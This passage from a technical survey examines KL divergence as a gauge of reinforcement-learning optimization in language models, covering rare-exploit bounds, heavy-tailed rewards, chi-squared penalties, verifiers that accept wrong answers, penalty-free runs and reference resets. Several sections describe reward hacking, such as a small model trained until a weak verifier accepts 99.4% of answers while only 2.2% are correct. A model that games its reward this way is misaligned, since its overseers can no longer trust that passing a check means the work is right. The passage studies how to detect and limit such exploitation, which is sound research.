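| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 20.7 |

A run that ends at hundreds of nats could have learned almost any exploit, however rare it was under the initial policy. At 100 nats, a policy could do something in every output that the initial policy would do about once in 10⁴³ outputs. But we can't tell from a KL this large whether the policy has learned a particular exploit, since the divergence may come from changes in wording.

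In practice, training can only reinforce an exploit after sampling it, which is a much tighter limit than the KL. But a run with a million outputs would include a one-in-10,000 behavior about 100 times, even if training never made it more common.

The exploit adds even less KL when KL is averaged over prompts. If a policy always uses the exploit on 1% of prompts and is unchanged on the rest, the average KL rises by only 0.09 nats. KL is therefore more useful as a warning sign when developers look at it prompt by prompt.

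The bound gives a useful guarantee when KL is small. At 0.1 nats, a behavior that started at one in 10,000 can't occur more than about 2.3% of the time. The bound depends on the behavior's probability under the initial policy, which may differ from the probability a careful person would assign to it.

In a related argument, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show theoretically that if the base policy is a Bayesian predictor of what a trusted person would do, a KL constraint to it does not reliably control an advanced agent. Roughly, a predictor that is unsure what the person would do must give some probability to things the person would never do, and the KL penalty for doing them is based only on the predictor's probability. They say that today's systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, though they found some evidence for its relevance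 when they trained a language model. They propose replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

### Heavy-tailed rewards

A policy gains the most from making a rare output more likely when that output's reward is enormous. For Gaussian rewards, this gain is limited because the reward gain at a KL of K is at most σ√(2K). Mroueh proves the same kind of bound for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. With heavier tails, there may be no such bound.

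A reward r is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Formally, exp(st) · P(r > t) goes to infinity for every s > 0. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy and has a finite mean, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

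The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of outputs scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these outputs scores more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/P(r > t)), which goes to zero as t grows if the tail is heavy.

Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. The average reward is then 1.5. One output in a billion scores above 1,000, and such outputs score 1,500 on average. Raising their share to 1% gives a KL of 0.15 nats, as the table shows, and increases the average reward by 15, or 17 standard deviations. A Gaussian reward could gain at most 0.55 standard deviations at that KL. If the threshold is a million instead, a share of one in 100,000 produces the same gain with a KL of only 0.0003 nats. With slightly larger shares, the average reward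 grows without limit as the threshold rises, while the KL still approaches zero.

Kwa and colleagues show that if the gold reward is light-tailed, its average can rise above its initial value by at most an amount that shrinks to zero with the KL. So as the KL goes to zero, the proxy reward can go to infinity while the gold reward ends no higher than where it started.

This result shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With a heavy-tailed reward, many policies score very high on the penalized objective, and Kwa and colleagues think the outcome would depend on the details of training. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the problem, so the theorem does not apply to a verifier that gives only 0 or 1. Exploiting such a verifier still requires a KL divergence of at most log(1/p).

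To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B Chat with the Starling model. The Pythia scores and the scores for Llama's texts were approximately Gaussian. The Starling scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a language model's outputs.

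Sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences with very high Starling scores. The best one had a log probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. With the same KL, best-of-n could pick the best of 1.7 million outputs.

The evidence is reassuring for these two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Other rewards may behave differently. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is its profit, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed.

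Light-tailed errors alone don't prevent overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty increases the optimal policy's gold reward without limit if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, so at least one of these conditions must have failed in their experiment. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on the gold reward, although they can't rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models.

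Even if a proxy's errors average zero at every level of quality, its very highest scores can go to mediocre outputs. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for those within one standard deviation of average, so the mediocre outputs with large positive errors score highest.

### Chi-squared divergence

One response is to measure change in a way that makes rare outputs more expensive. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the *chi-squared divergence*:

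χ² = E[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) − 1 ]

Like KL, chi-squared divergence averages over the policy's outputs, but it uses the probability ratio where KL uses the ratio's logarithm. Always giving an answer that had a probability of 1/10,000 under the reference policy gives a KL of 9.2 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 9,999. In the heavy-tailed example, moving the threshold from 1,000 to a million lowers the KL from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to 100 million.

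Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and gold rewards have a correlation of r > 0 under the initial policy. For any trained policy they then prove

gold gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

where each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the initial policy.

The proof is short. Scale both rewards to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one under the initial policy, and let w = π/π₀ − 1. The gain in any reward is the average of w times that reward over the initial policy's outputs, and χ² is the average of w². A correlation of r means that

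proxy = r · gold + √(1 − r²) · e

where e is an error with a standard deviation of one that is uncorrelated with the gold reward. The proxy gain is therefore r times the gold gain plus √(1 − r²) times the average of w · e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most √χ², and rearranging gives the result. The error may depend on quality in any other way, which makes this a stronger guarantee than one that needs independence.

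However, the guarantee is useful only for small changes. For best-of-n, Mroueh gives an upper bound of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) on the chi-squared divergence. Suppose the proxy reward is Gaussian and its correlation r with the gold reward is 0.9. For n = 4, the proxy gain is 1.03 standard deviations and χ² is at most 1.29, so the gold reward must rise by at least 0.59 standard deviations. For n = 1,000, the proxy gain is 3.24 but the bound on χ² is 499, so the guarantee is only that the gold reward falls by no more than 7.2 standard deviations. To guarantee any improvement at n = 1,000, the correlation would have to be about 0.99.

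The guarantee is much weaker for long runs, because χ² is always at least exp(KL) − 1. At 20 nats, the Gaussian bound limits the proxy gain to 6.3 standard deviations, while √χ² is at least 22,000. Even the largest possible proxy gain would guarantee an improvement only if the correlation were above 0.9999999. A chi-squared penalty may still be useful for keeping a policy close to its starting point, but chi-squared divergence is a poor scale for runs that have already moved far from it.

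Laidlaw and colleagues also change the divergence to compare how often the two policies visit each state, or each combination of state and action, instead of their action probabilities. They do this because small changes in actions can add up to very different situations in a simulation where each action affects what happens next. In their glucose-monitoring task, a policy that gave patients slightly less insulin at each step eventually left their glucose levels far outside the healthy range. When a language model writes a single reply, comparing visits is the same as comparing the probabilities of its outputs. The two measures differ when an agent uses tools or holds a long conversation.

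The experiments compared KL and chi-squared penalties, on actions alone and on visited states and actions together, in five environments. Including visited states clearly mattered. In the glucose task, the initial policy had a gold reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and training with the usual KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than no training. A KL penalty on visited states and actions gave −48.9, and the chi-squared version gave −47.6. Switching from KL to chi-squared mattered less in that task, but it helped a great deal in a small grid world and gave slightly worse results in one version of a pandemic simulation.

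For the language model, a larger reward model provided the gold reward. The initial policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, with standard deviations across five runs of 0.27 and 0.07. Results with chi-squared varied less between runs, but the difference in average quality is too small to matter much. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best penalty strength for each method using the gold reward, which a developer usually can't do.

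### Forward KL and lost solutions

The forward KL averages over outputs from the initial policy, so it is sensitive to outputs that training has made rare. Suppose the initial policy solves a problem in ten equally likely ways, and training puts almost all the probability on one of them. If each of the other nine now has a probability of one in a million, the forward KL is 10.1 nats, and at one in a billion it is 16.3. The reverse KL is about log 10, or 2.3 nats, in both cases.

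Huang, Wu and colleagues tracked both directions of KL divergence in a mathematics run (*ARMOR*, July 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, until its score on problems from the AIME 2024 competition peaked. They then continued training from that checkpoint, which also served as the reference policy, with KL penalties of different strengths. Both divergences are therefore measured against that checkpoint, not the initial policy.

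Without a penalty, the competition score fell while training reward kept rising. Penalties with β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the fall. With β = 1, the score was stable but hardly improved. After 100 further steps, stronger penalties had reduced the KL sharply but the forward KL much less. Huang and colleagues conclude that the policies were dropping good solutions from the reference policy, and that this added little to the KL.

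To test this, they added one correct output from the reference policy to each group of samples, which stopped the collapse. This addition and a change to the training objective together raised the average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 40.6 to 45.8 for the first model and from 45.6 to 54.3 for a second, Qwen3-8B-Base.

Huang and colleagues call the failure over-optimization, but it is closer to overfitting. The same kind of answer check provided the reward in training and in validation, and the policy did well on its training problems but worse on new ones. The result still shows that a low KL from a good checkpoint does not ensure that a model keeps that checkpoint's abilities.

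Forward KL has the opposite weakness. If a policy raises an exploit from one in 10,000 outputs to half of them and scales down everything else evenly, the KL is 3.9 nats but the forward KL is only 0.69. A high forward KL isn't necessarily bad. Mroueh's upper bound on forward KL for best-of-n is n − 1 − log n, or 992 nats for n = 1,000, because best-of-n almost never returns the outputs that scored badly. Logging both directions makes sense, but neither can replace checking the outputs.

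### What a KL limit guarantees about verifier errors

The same is true when the reward comes from a verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, September 2026) studies verifiers that accept every correct answer but also some wrong ones, and examines what a KL penalty can guarantee about the probability of these accepted errors.

They consider an idealized run that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, starting from the reference policy. The penalized objective, acceptance rate minus β · KL, then never falls. The acceptance rate can't exceed 1, so

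KL ≤ (1 − initial acceptance rate) / β

A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the probability of accepted errors to √(KL/2).

With typical settings these limits are very loose. DeepSeek used a β of 0.001 for R1, according to Huang and colleagues. With that β, if half the answers pass at the start, the KL could reach 500 nats. Pinsker's inequality gives no information above 2 nats, because the limit there is already 100 percentage points. Keeping the change within 10 points requires a KL below 0.02 nats, and guaranteeing that would take a β of 25.

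The limit for rare behaviors is tighter if the initial error rate is known to be low. At 0.02 nats, an error rate that started at one in 10,000 can rise only to about 0.6%. But neither limit determines whether errors become more or less common.

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee fewer errors among the accepted answers without losing correct ones, unless it has information about correctness beyond the training record. For any division of the accepted answers into correct ones and errors, swapping the two labels leaves the verifier's rewards, the gradients and the KL unchanged. A method that reduced errors under one labeling would therefore reduce correct answers under the other.

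An experiment with a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, demonstrated the problem. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of its answer. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. Before reinforcement learning, the model was fine-tuned on a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted and 40% answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

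Moya and colleagues then repeated the training, but audited whether accepted answers were correct and used the results to push the policy away from errors. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of test answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

In the run without audits, accepted errors made up 97.2% of answers, the same share that correct answers reached with full auditing. If the starting model matched its fine-tuning mix, each share rose from 30% to 97.2%. Either change requires a KL divergence of at least 1.05 nats.

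## Runs without a KL penalty and with a moving reference

Many long reinforcement learning runs now have no KL penalty. KL can still be a useful measure of optimization in such runs, since Gao and colleagues derived their reinforcement learning law from runs without a penalty. But dropping the penalty affects how far a run can go, and often whether anyone measures KL. Other developers keep a penalty but move its reference policy during the run, so the KL they log is no longer the KL from the initial policy.

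### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty in a separate experiment, using several values of β and a policy and proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. With stronger penalties, KL levelled off and gold reward settled earlier. But when they plotted gold reward against KL, all the runs followed the same curve. A penalized run that ended at a given KL had about the same gold reward as an unpenalized run when it reached that KL, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

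Proxy reward, however, was higher in the penalized runs at the same KL. This makes sense because a penalty discourages changes that increase KL without raising proxy reward. But gold reward was no higher, so the penalty only widened the gap between the two. The other experiments left the penalty out for this reason.

The result supports using KL as a measure of optimization, since runs that reached the same KL under different objectives had the same gold reward. However, it comes from one pair of model sizes with mostly default PPO settings, and Gao and colleagues warn that they saw signs it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Fixing the penalty coefficient β is also an unreliable way to decide where a run stops, because Ziegler and colleagues saw runs with the same β end at quite different KLs. A developer who measures KL can instead stop the run at a chosen value.

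### What clipping still limits

PPO and GRPO clip their updates, so a run without a KL penalty is still somewhat constrained. Gao and colleagues describe PPO's objective as containing an implicit penalty on divergence from a recent policy, which makes KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly. The implicit penalty also seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and the researchers do not know why.

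Clipping limits change relative to the policy that generated the current batch, so the limit moves as the policy does. With the usual setting of 0.2, a batch stops directly raising the probability of a token that starts at 1% once it reaches 1.2%. The next batch starts from 1.2%, and after 25 such batches the probability could be above 90%. Even within a single batch, updates to other tokens can carry a token past the limit, and a token that starts at 90% has no effective upper limit because a 20% increase would take it past 100%.

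Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) loosened the limit in *DAPO*, raising the upper setting to 0.28 because the usual one slowed the rise in probability of rare tokens that the policy needed to try more often. At 0.28, a token's probability could rise from 1% to 90% in 19 batches.

### Why long reasoning runs dropped the penalty

Yu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems, using an answer check as the reward and allowing outputs of up to 20,480 tokens. They argue that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its initial policy, so it need not be kept close. Their model scored 50% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. DeepSeek's run on the same base model had reached 47% with twice as many training steps.

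These scores don't show the effect of removing the KL penalty, because the paper never tests that change on its own. It breaks the 20-point gain down into five other changes, added one at a time. The largest step, 8 points, came from skipping prompts that the policy always or never solved.

Two other projects did test the penalty's effect, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey by Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025). Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained models of up to 32 billion parameters with PPO, found that the penalty was not essential and that it held back the growth in output length. Skywork-OR1 started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. With a penalty, its KL quickly dropped toward zero and its AIME 2024 score stopped improving. A KL near zero means that the policy was almost back at the reference, so the penalty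 was undoing what training had changed. Skywork-OR1 then left the penalty out, and its mathematics model scored 69.8% on AIME 2024, up from 55.5% for the starting model, though other parts of the training also contributed.

Zhang and colleagues list three more projects that dropped the penalty and got strong results (Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo), and two that kept it and also improved substantially (Light-R1 and Logic-RL). Dropping the penalty has since spread to larger open-weight models. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent examples in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They consider dropping it riskier when the reward comes from a reward model or a language model acting as judge than when it comes from a fixed rule.

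### Evidence for keeping a small penalty

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, makes the most extensive case for the penalty. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. The penalty coefficient β was only 0.0001. In a comparison without the penalty, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its token choices are, collapsed early in training. The small penalty reduced this problem, as did a looser clipping limit, and the final run used both. That run improved average scores by about 15% in mathematics (the paper gives both 14.7% and 15.7%) and 13.9% in programming.

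Liu and colleagues argue that dropping the penalty suits base models, while a model that already reasons coherently benefits from keeping it. The Skywork-OR1 result doesn't fit this well, because that project also started from a distilled reasoning model and found the penalty harmful. One difference is that Liu and colleagues periodically reset their reference policy, so the penalty didn't keep pulling the policy back to where it began. The penalties may also have been implemented differently, since some common implementations get the gradient of the KL term wrong.

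Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, report a more severe failure in Qwen2-VL models trained to answer questions about the layout of rooms shown in videos. Training easily collapsed without a KL penalty (β = 0), but a β of 0.0001 prevented this. With the penalty, the 2-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 23.3 to 35.4. The evidence for the collapse is a curve of the format reward, the part of the reward given for presenting an answer in the required form. They suggest that the collapse may be specific to this kind of problem.

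The effect of such a small coefficient is surprising, since a KL of 100 nats would reduce the reward by only 0.01. One possible explanation is that when every output in a group gets the same reward, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so the KL term is the only part of the objective that still has a gradient.

Whether a model does better with or without a KL penalty can depend on when it is tested and on which benchmark. Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images and text, both ways. On the mathematics benchmark MathVista, the model improved from 57.8 to 64.1 without the penalty but only to 60.5 with it. On MathVerse, it scored 38.9 without the penalty and 37.5 with it. These appear to be each run's best scores. Later in training, the unpenalized run got worse while the penalized one kept improving slowly, and the unpenalized model also did worse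 on general benchmarks. Hong and colleagues attribute this to forgetting.

Weakening the KL penalty for correct answers to hard problems gave the best results. If only one of eight sampled answers is correct, its penalty has 29% of the usual weight. This variant scored 66.1 on MathVista and 40.1 on MathVerse. These results suggest that a uniform penalty limited some useful changes, though the experiments covered only one small model.

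### What is lost with the penalty

A strong penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference. Under the bound Moya and colleagues derived, an idealized run that starts with half its answers passing can't exceed 5 nats with β = 0.1, but it could reach 5,000 with β = 0.0001. Many GRPO implementations also average the penalty over the tokens of an output, which makes it even weaker for long outputs. The small penalties in the NVIDIA and visual-spatial runs may have kept training stable, but they put almost no limit on total KL, so setting them to zero removes little protection against a large KL.

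A run without a KL penalty may also lose the KL measurement. To compute KL, the software has to run each sampled output through the initial policy as well, which means keeping a second model in memory. Training without a penalty doesn't need this model, and leaving it out saves memory and time. Zhang and colleagues describe one method, GPG, that drops the reference model and the value function partly for this reason. A run without the penalty can still log KL, as the OLMo run that Lambert shows did with β at zero.

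A developer who has kept the initial policy and some checkpoints can recover the KL later. For each checkpoint, the developer samples outputs from it on a fixed set of prompts, computes their log probabilities under both the checkpoint and the initial policy, and averages the difference. Saved training outputs can replace new samples if their probabilities under the policy that generated them were also logged.

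Measuring KL divergence from saved checkpoints takes little compute compared with training. Yu and colleagues sampled 8,192 outputs at every training step, 16 for each of 512 prompts. Generating 1,000 outputs from each of 20 checkpoints would take about as much sampling as two and a half of those steps. But these measurements can't detect a brief spike between two checkpoints, and outsiders can make them only if the developer releases both the initial policy and the checkpoints.

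Some warning signs can be measured without a reference model. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on school mathematics problems with a language model as the judge, and the gradient grew just as true accuracy collapsed. They got better results by penalizing large gradients than by penalizing KL. Their theoretical explanation assumes a Gaussian policy with continuous actions, so the evidence for language models comes from the experiments.

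### Resetting the reference policy

Liu and colleagues found that the KL term could dominate the loss as training went on, so that the policy nearly stopped changing. To address this, they used a *reference reset*, in which they copied the current policy into the reference and cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients. They did this when validation scores fell or stopped improving, over a sequence of eight runs that each continued from the one before.

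The first reset gives the clearest comparison. When the first run continued without a reset, its scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset with otherwise unchanged settings, validation scores continued to improve. The data, the reward, the number of samples and the maximum output length also changed at later stages, so it is hard to say how much the later resets contributed. Even the first reset's benefit may have come from clearing the optimizer rather than from moving the reference.

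Other developers replace the reference with the current policy at regular intervals. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, gave higher rewards to correct answers with shorter reasoning. A policy that changed too quickly under this reward could learn to stop early and forget how to reason, so they penalized KL from a regularly updated reference. They compare this to a trust region, which limits how far the policy can move in each stage of training.

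With resets, the penalty no longer limits how far the whole run can go. This follows from the formula for the optimum of the penalized objective. The first stage multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If the result becomes the new reference, the second stage multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k stages that each reach their optimum,

π_k(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

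This is the optimum of a single run with a penalty of β/k. In the example with two answers, the odds of answer A go from 1:1 to 9:1 in the first stage, to 81:1 in the second, and to 729:1 in the third.

When each stage uses the previous stage's final policy as its reference, the logged KL understates how far the policy has moved from the initial one. For a Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ and a KL coefficient β, each stage ends with a KL of σ²/(2β²) from its own reference, but the KL from the initial policy after k stages is k² times as large. With β = σ and eight stages, the logged KL never exceeds 0.5 nats, while the KL from the initial policy reaches 32 nats. Real stages may stop well before their optimum, so the difference will usually be less regular.

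### Why the KLs of separate stages do not add up

Adding up the KL of each stage can give a total that is too low or too high, depending on whether later stages continue the earlier changes or reverse them. In the last example, the sum is 4 nats, but the correct value is 32.

Gaussians with a variance of one in every direction make this easy to see. Suppose the policy starts as one of these, centered at zero, and training moves its center by a vector m. The log ratio at a point y is m · y − |m|²/2. Under the new policy, the average of m · y is |m|², so

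KL = |m|²/2

A shift of length 1 therefore has a KL of 0.5 nats. Suppose training makes two such shifts, with a reset in between. The KL from the initial policy then depends on the angle between the two shifts.

| Direction of the second shift | Sum of the two KLs | KL from the initial policy | Sum of the two d | d from the initial policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
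| At right angles | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Opposite | 1.0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |

When a run resets its reference policy, the KLs measured between resets add up to the total KL from the initial policy only if the policy's shifts are at right angles to each other. The KL distances, d = √KL, add up to the total distance only if the shifts are all in the same direction. A log that restarts at each reset looks the same whichever direction the shifts take.

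For any distributions, the correction has an exact form. Let π₁ be the policy at the reset and π₂ the policy at the end. Splitting log(π₂/π₀) into log(π₂/π₁) + log(π₁/π₀) gives

KL(π₂ ‖ π₀) = KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) + KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) + { E₂[log(π₁/π₀)] − E₁[log(π₁/π₀)] }

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over outputs from π₁ and π₂. The part in braces is positive if the second stage makes the outputs that the first stage favored even more common, and negative if it makes them rarer.

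The correction can be large for a rare exploit. Suppose the initial policy uses an exploit once in a million outputs. The first stage raises this to 1%, which requires 0.08 nats. After a reset, the second stage raises it to 100%, which requires another 4.6 nats. The sum is 4.7 nats, but the KL from the initial policy is at least 13.8. The KL distances (the square roots of these values) also add up to too little, 2.43 instead of 3.72, which can't happen with the shifted Gaussians.

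The simplest solution is to keep the initial policy as a second reference, used only for measurement. Developers can then record KL from both references, though this requires another pass over the sampled outputs. The same solution applies when they train in several stages with different data or rewards, or start a new run from an earlier run's best checkpoint, as Huang and colleagues did.

### Iterated training with new reward models

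Gao and colleagues needed an assumption about how stages add up when they applied their law to iterated training. In this procedure, developers periodically collect new comparisons of the current policy's outputs, train a new reward model on them and continue. The paper assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that d adds up across rounds. If k equal rounds cover a total distance d, each covers d/k and gains (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)). Adding the rounds gives

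R = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

Gold reward is higher than in a single run to the same d by β · d · log k. In the earlier illustration with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a single run peaks at d = 4.48 with a gold reward of 0.90. Four rounds covering the same distance would reach 2.14.

As the Gaussian example shows, d adds up across rounds if every round moves the policy in the same direction. Gao and colleagues based their assumption that d adds up on their own runs, where it grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as it would if the policy moved steadily in one direction. But each of those runs used one fixed reward model. A new reward model is supposed to correct the errors of the old one, so the next round should partly reverse what the policy learned by exploiting them. The assumption is therefore least plausible when iterated training works as intended.

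Suppose that each of four rounds reaches its own peak, 20.1 nats from where the round began. By the law, each round gains 0.90, for a total of 3.6. If the rounds all go in the same direction, the KL from the initial policy is 16 times 20.1, or 321 nats, and the formula correctly gives 3.6. If they are at right angles to each other, the KL is 80 nats, and the formula gives 3.0. If they partly cancel and leave a KL of 20 nats, the formula gives 2.1.

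The other assumption is doubtful too. The larger of the paper's two policies started better and gained less, so later rounds probably also have less to gain. Gao and colleagues say the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds. It has to fail eventually, because log k grows without limit and so would the predicted gold reward.

To predict overoptimization within a round, it makes sense to measure KL from the policy whose outputs trained the current reward model, since the reward model should be most accurate on outputs like those. Resetting the reference without retraining the reward model doesn't make the reward more accurate, so KL from the initial policy remains the relevant measure.

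### Path length, and runs in which KL falls

The Anthropic researchers who first noticed the straight line in √KL proposed replacing √KL with a geodesic length in *Fisher geometry*. They presented this as one of their bolder guesses and did not test it. A geodesic is the shortest path between two policies. In this geometry, a small change to the policy has a length of about √(2 · KL), and the length of a longer path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps.

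For the shifted Gaussians, the shortest path that stays within that family is a straight line of length √(2 · KL), so nothing is gained over d. If the path may pass through any distribution over outputs, its length has a closed form:

2 · arccos( Σ √( π(y | x) · π₀(y | x) ) )

The sum can't be negative, so this length never exceeds 3.14. A policy that always gives an answer whose initial probability was 1% has a length of 2.94. If the initial probability was one in a million, the length is 3.14, although the KL rises from 4.6 to 13.8 nats. This version of the length would barely change during most of a long run. A geodesic restricted to policies that the network can represent could be longer, but it would be very hard to compute.

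The length of the path that training took is easier to estimate, by summing √(2 · KL) over each pair of consecutive checkpoints. In the table above, this sum is 2 in all three cases. Path length never decreases, and estimating it doesn't require access to the initial policy once training is under way.

Path length also counts movement that cancels out, so it measures how much the policy has moved around better than how different it has become. A run of 100 steps of length 0.1 in random directions has a path length of 10, yet it typically ends only about 1 from where it began, at a KL of about 0.5 nats. If the developer saved checkpoints only at the start and the end, the measured length would be about 1. Measured path length therefore depends on how often the developer saves the policy, and two runs are comparable only if their checkpoints are equally far apart.

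KL can fall during a run. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary PPO training with a method that spreads the reward over the tokens of an output. When they plotted reward against KL, the curves for the ordinary runs were hook-shaped because KL rose too far and then fell as training converged. These runs had a penalty and a target for KL, which probably explains why it fell. Without a penalty, there is less to pull the policy back, but KL can still fluctuate, as it did in the OLMo run.

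KL can fall while the policy keeps what it learned. Suppose training moves a Gaussian policy one unit in a direction that improves the reward and one unit in an irrelevant direction, which gives a KL of 1.0. If the policy later drops the irrelevant change, KL falls to 0.5 while the reward stays the same.

No law that gives gold reward as a function of d can fit a hook, because the policy passes through the same KL twice with different rewards. Gao and colleagues did not face this problem because KL rose almost steadily in the runs they used. For long runs, it is safer to plot KL and reward separately against training steps before fitting one to the other. Chan and colleagues also warn that a rule that stops training when KL first crosses a limit may do so before the policy has settled at a lower KL.

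## Very long outputs

Total KL is a sum over tokens, so it grows with the length of the output. A per-token KL of 0.005 nats is small, equivalent to shifting a choice between two tokens from 50/50 to 55/45. It adds up to 2.5 nats over 500 tokens and 150 nats over 30,000 tokens.

The formula for best-of-n, in contrast, does not include length. Best-of-32 has a KL of about 2.5 nats whether the outputs are 50 tokens long or 30,000. To reach 150 nats, n would have to exceed 10⁶⁵. A policy that writes 30,000 tokens can reach 150 nats through changes that would be hard to notice at any single token, so 150 nats probably does not mean as much optimization in a long output as in a short one.

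### How long the outputs are

The early experiments used continuations and summaries of a few dozen tokens, but reasoning models write far more. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO, and the median length of its training outputs grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens. On AIME competition problems, the model averaged 3,248 tokens before training and 6,504 after it, with a limit of 8,192. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) set a higher limit of 31,744 tokens for Olmo-3-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark. The base model averaged 4,625 tokens and the version trained with reinforcement learning averaged 9,408, with 19% of the trained model's outputs reaching the limit.

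Newer or larger models don't necessarily write more. The trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero* (2026) averaged 6,368 tokens on the AIME problems that it and four other models all solved, less than half as many as the others. In their survey of DeepSeek-R1 replications, Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning traces of more than 20,000 tokens were rare in public datasets collected from DeepSeek-R1. An output of 30,000 tokens is therefore closer to the limits that developers set than to a typical length. For example, the DeepSeek-R1 settings in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of an open-source training library, cap outputs at 32,768 tokens.

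### When length grows during a run

Total KL depends on both length and per-token KL:

total KL = mean length × per-token KL

If length triples while per-token KL halves, total KL rises by 50%. The two measures then move in opposite directions during the same run.

Some of the rise in total KL can come from the change in length alone. Suppose the initial policy has a 1 in 500 chance of stopping at each token, and training only lowers this to 1 in 5,000. Mean length grows from 500 to 5,000 tokens. If we treat length as continuous, the log ratio for an output of ℓ tokens is ℓ/500 − ℓ/5,000 − log 10. The total KL is the average of this ratio under the new policy, which is 10 − 1 − 2.3, or 6.7 nats.

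When outputs grow longer during a run, the error in a log of per-token KL changes, which distorts the overoptimization curve. For example, a run might follow the reinforcement learning law in total KL, with illustrative coefficients α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, while its outputs become ten times as long.

| Mean length (tokens) | Total KL (nats) | Per-token KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.85 |
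| 2,500 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.90 |
| 6,000 | 42 | 0.007 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 0.006 | 0.70 |

The factor between the two columns shrinks from 1/1,000 to 1/10,000, so a developer who logged only per-token KL would think the policy was moving back toward the initial policy when it was passing its peak and getting worse.

Much smaller changes in length also matter. If length doubles while total KL rises from 4 to 16 nats, per-token KL only doubles. This understates the increase, the same error that earlier raised the predicted peak from 0.90 to 1.47.

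All this assumes that gold reward depends on total KL. If it depended on per-token KL instead, the error would change on the total KL axis. Experiments with outputs of roughly constant length can't show which one it depends on, because total KL and per-token KL then differ only by a roughly constant factor.

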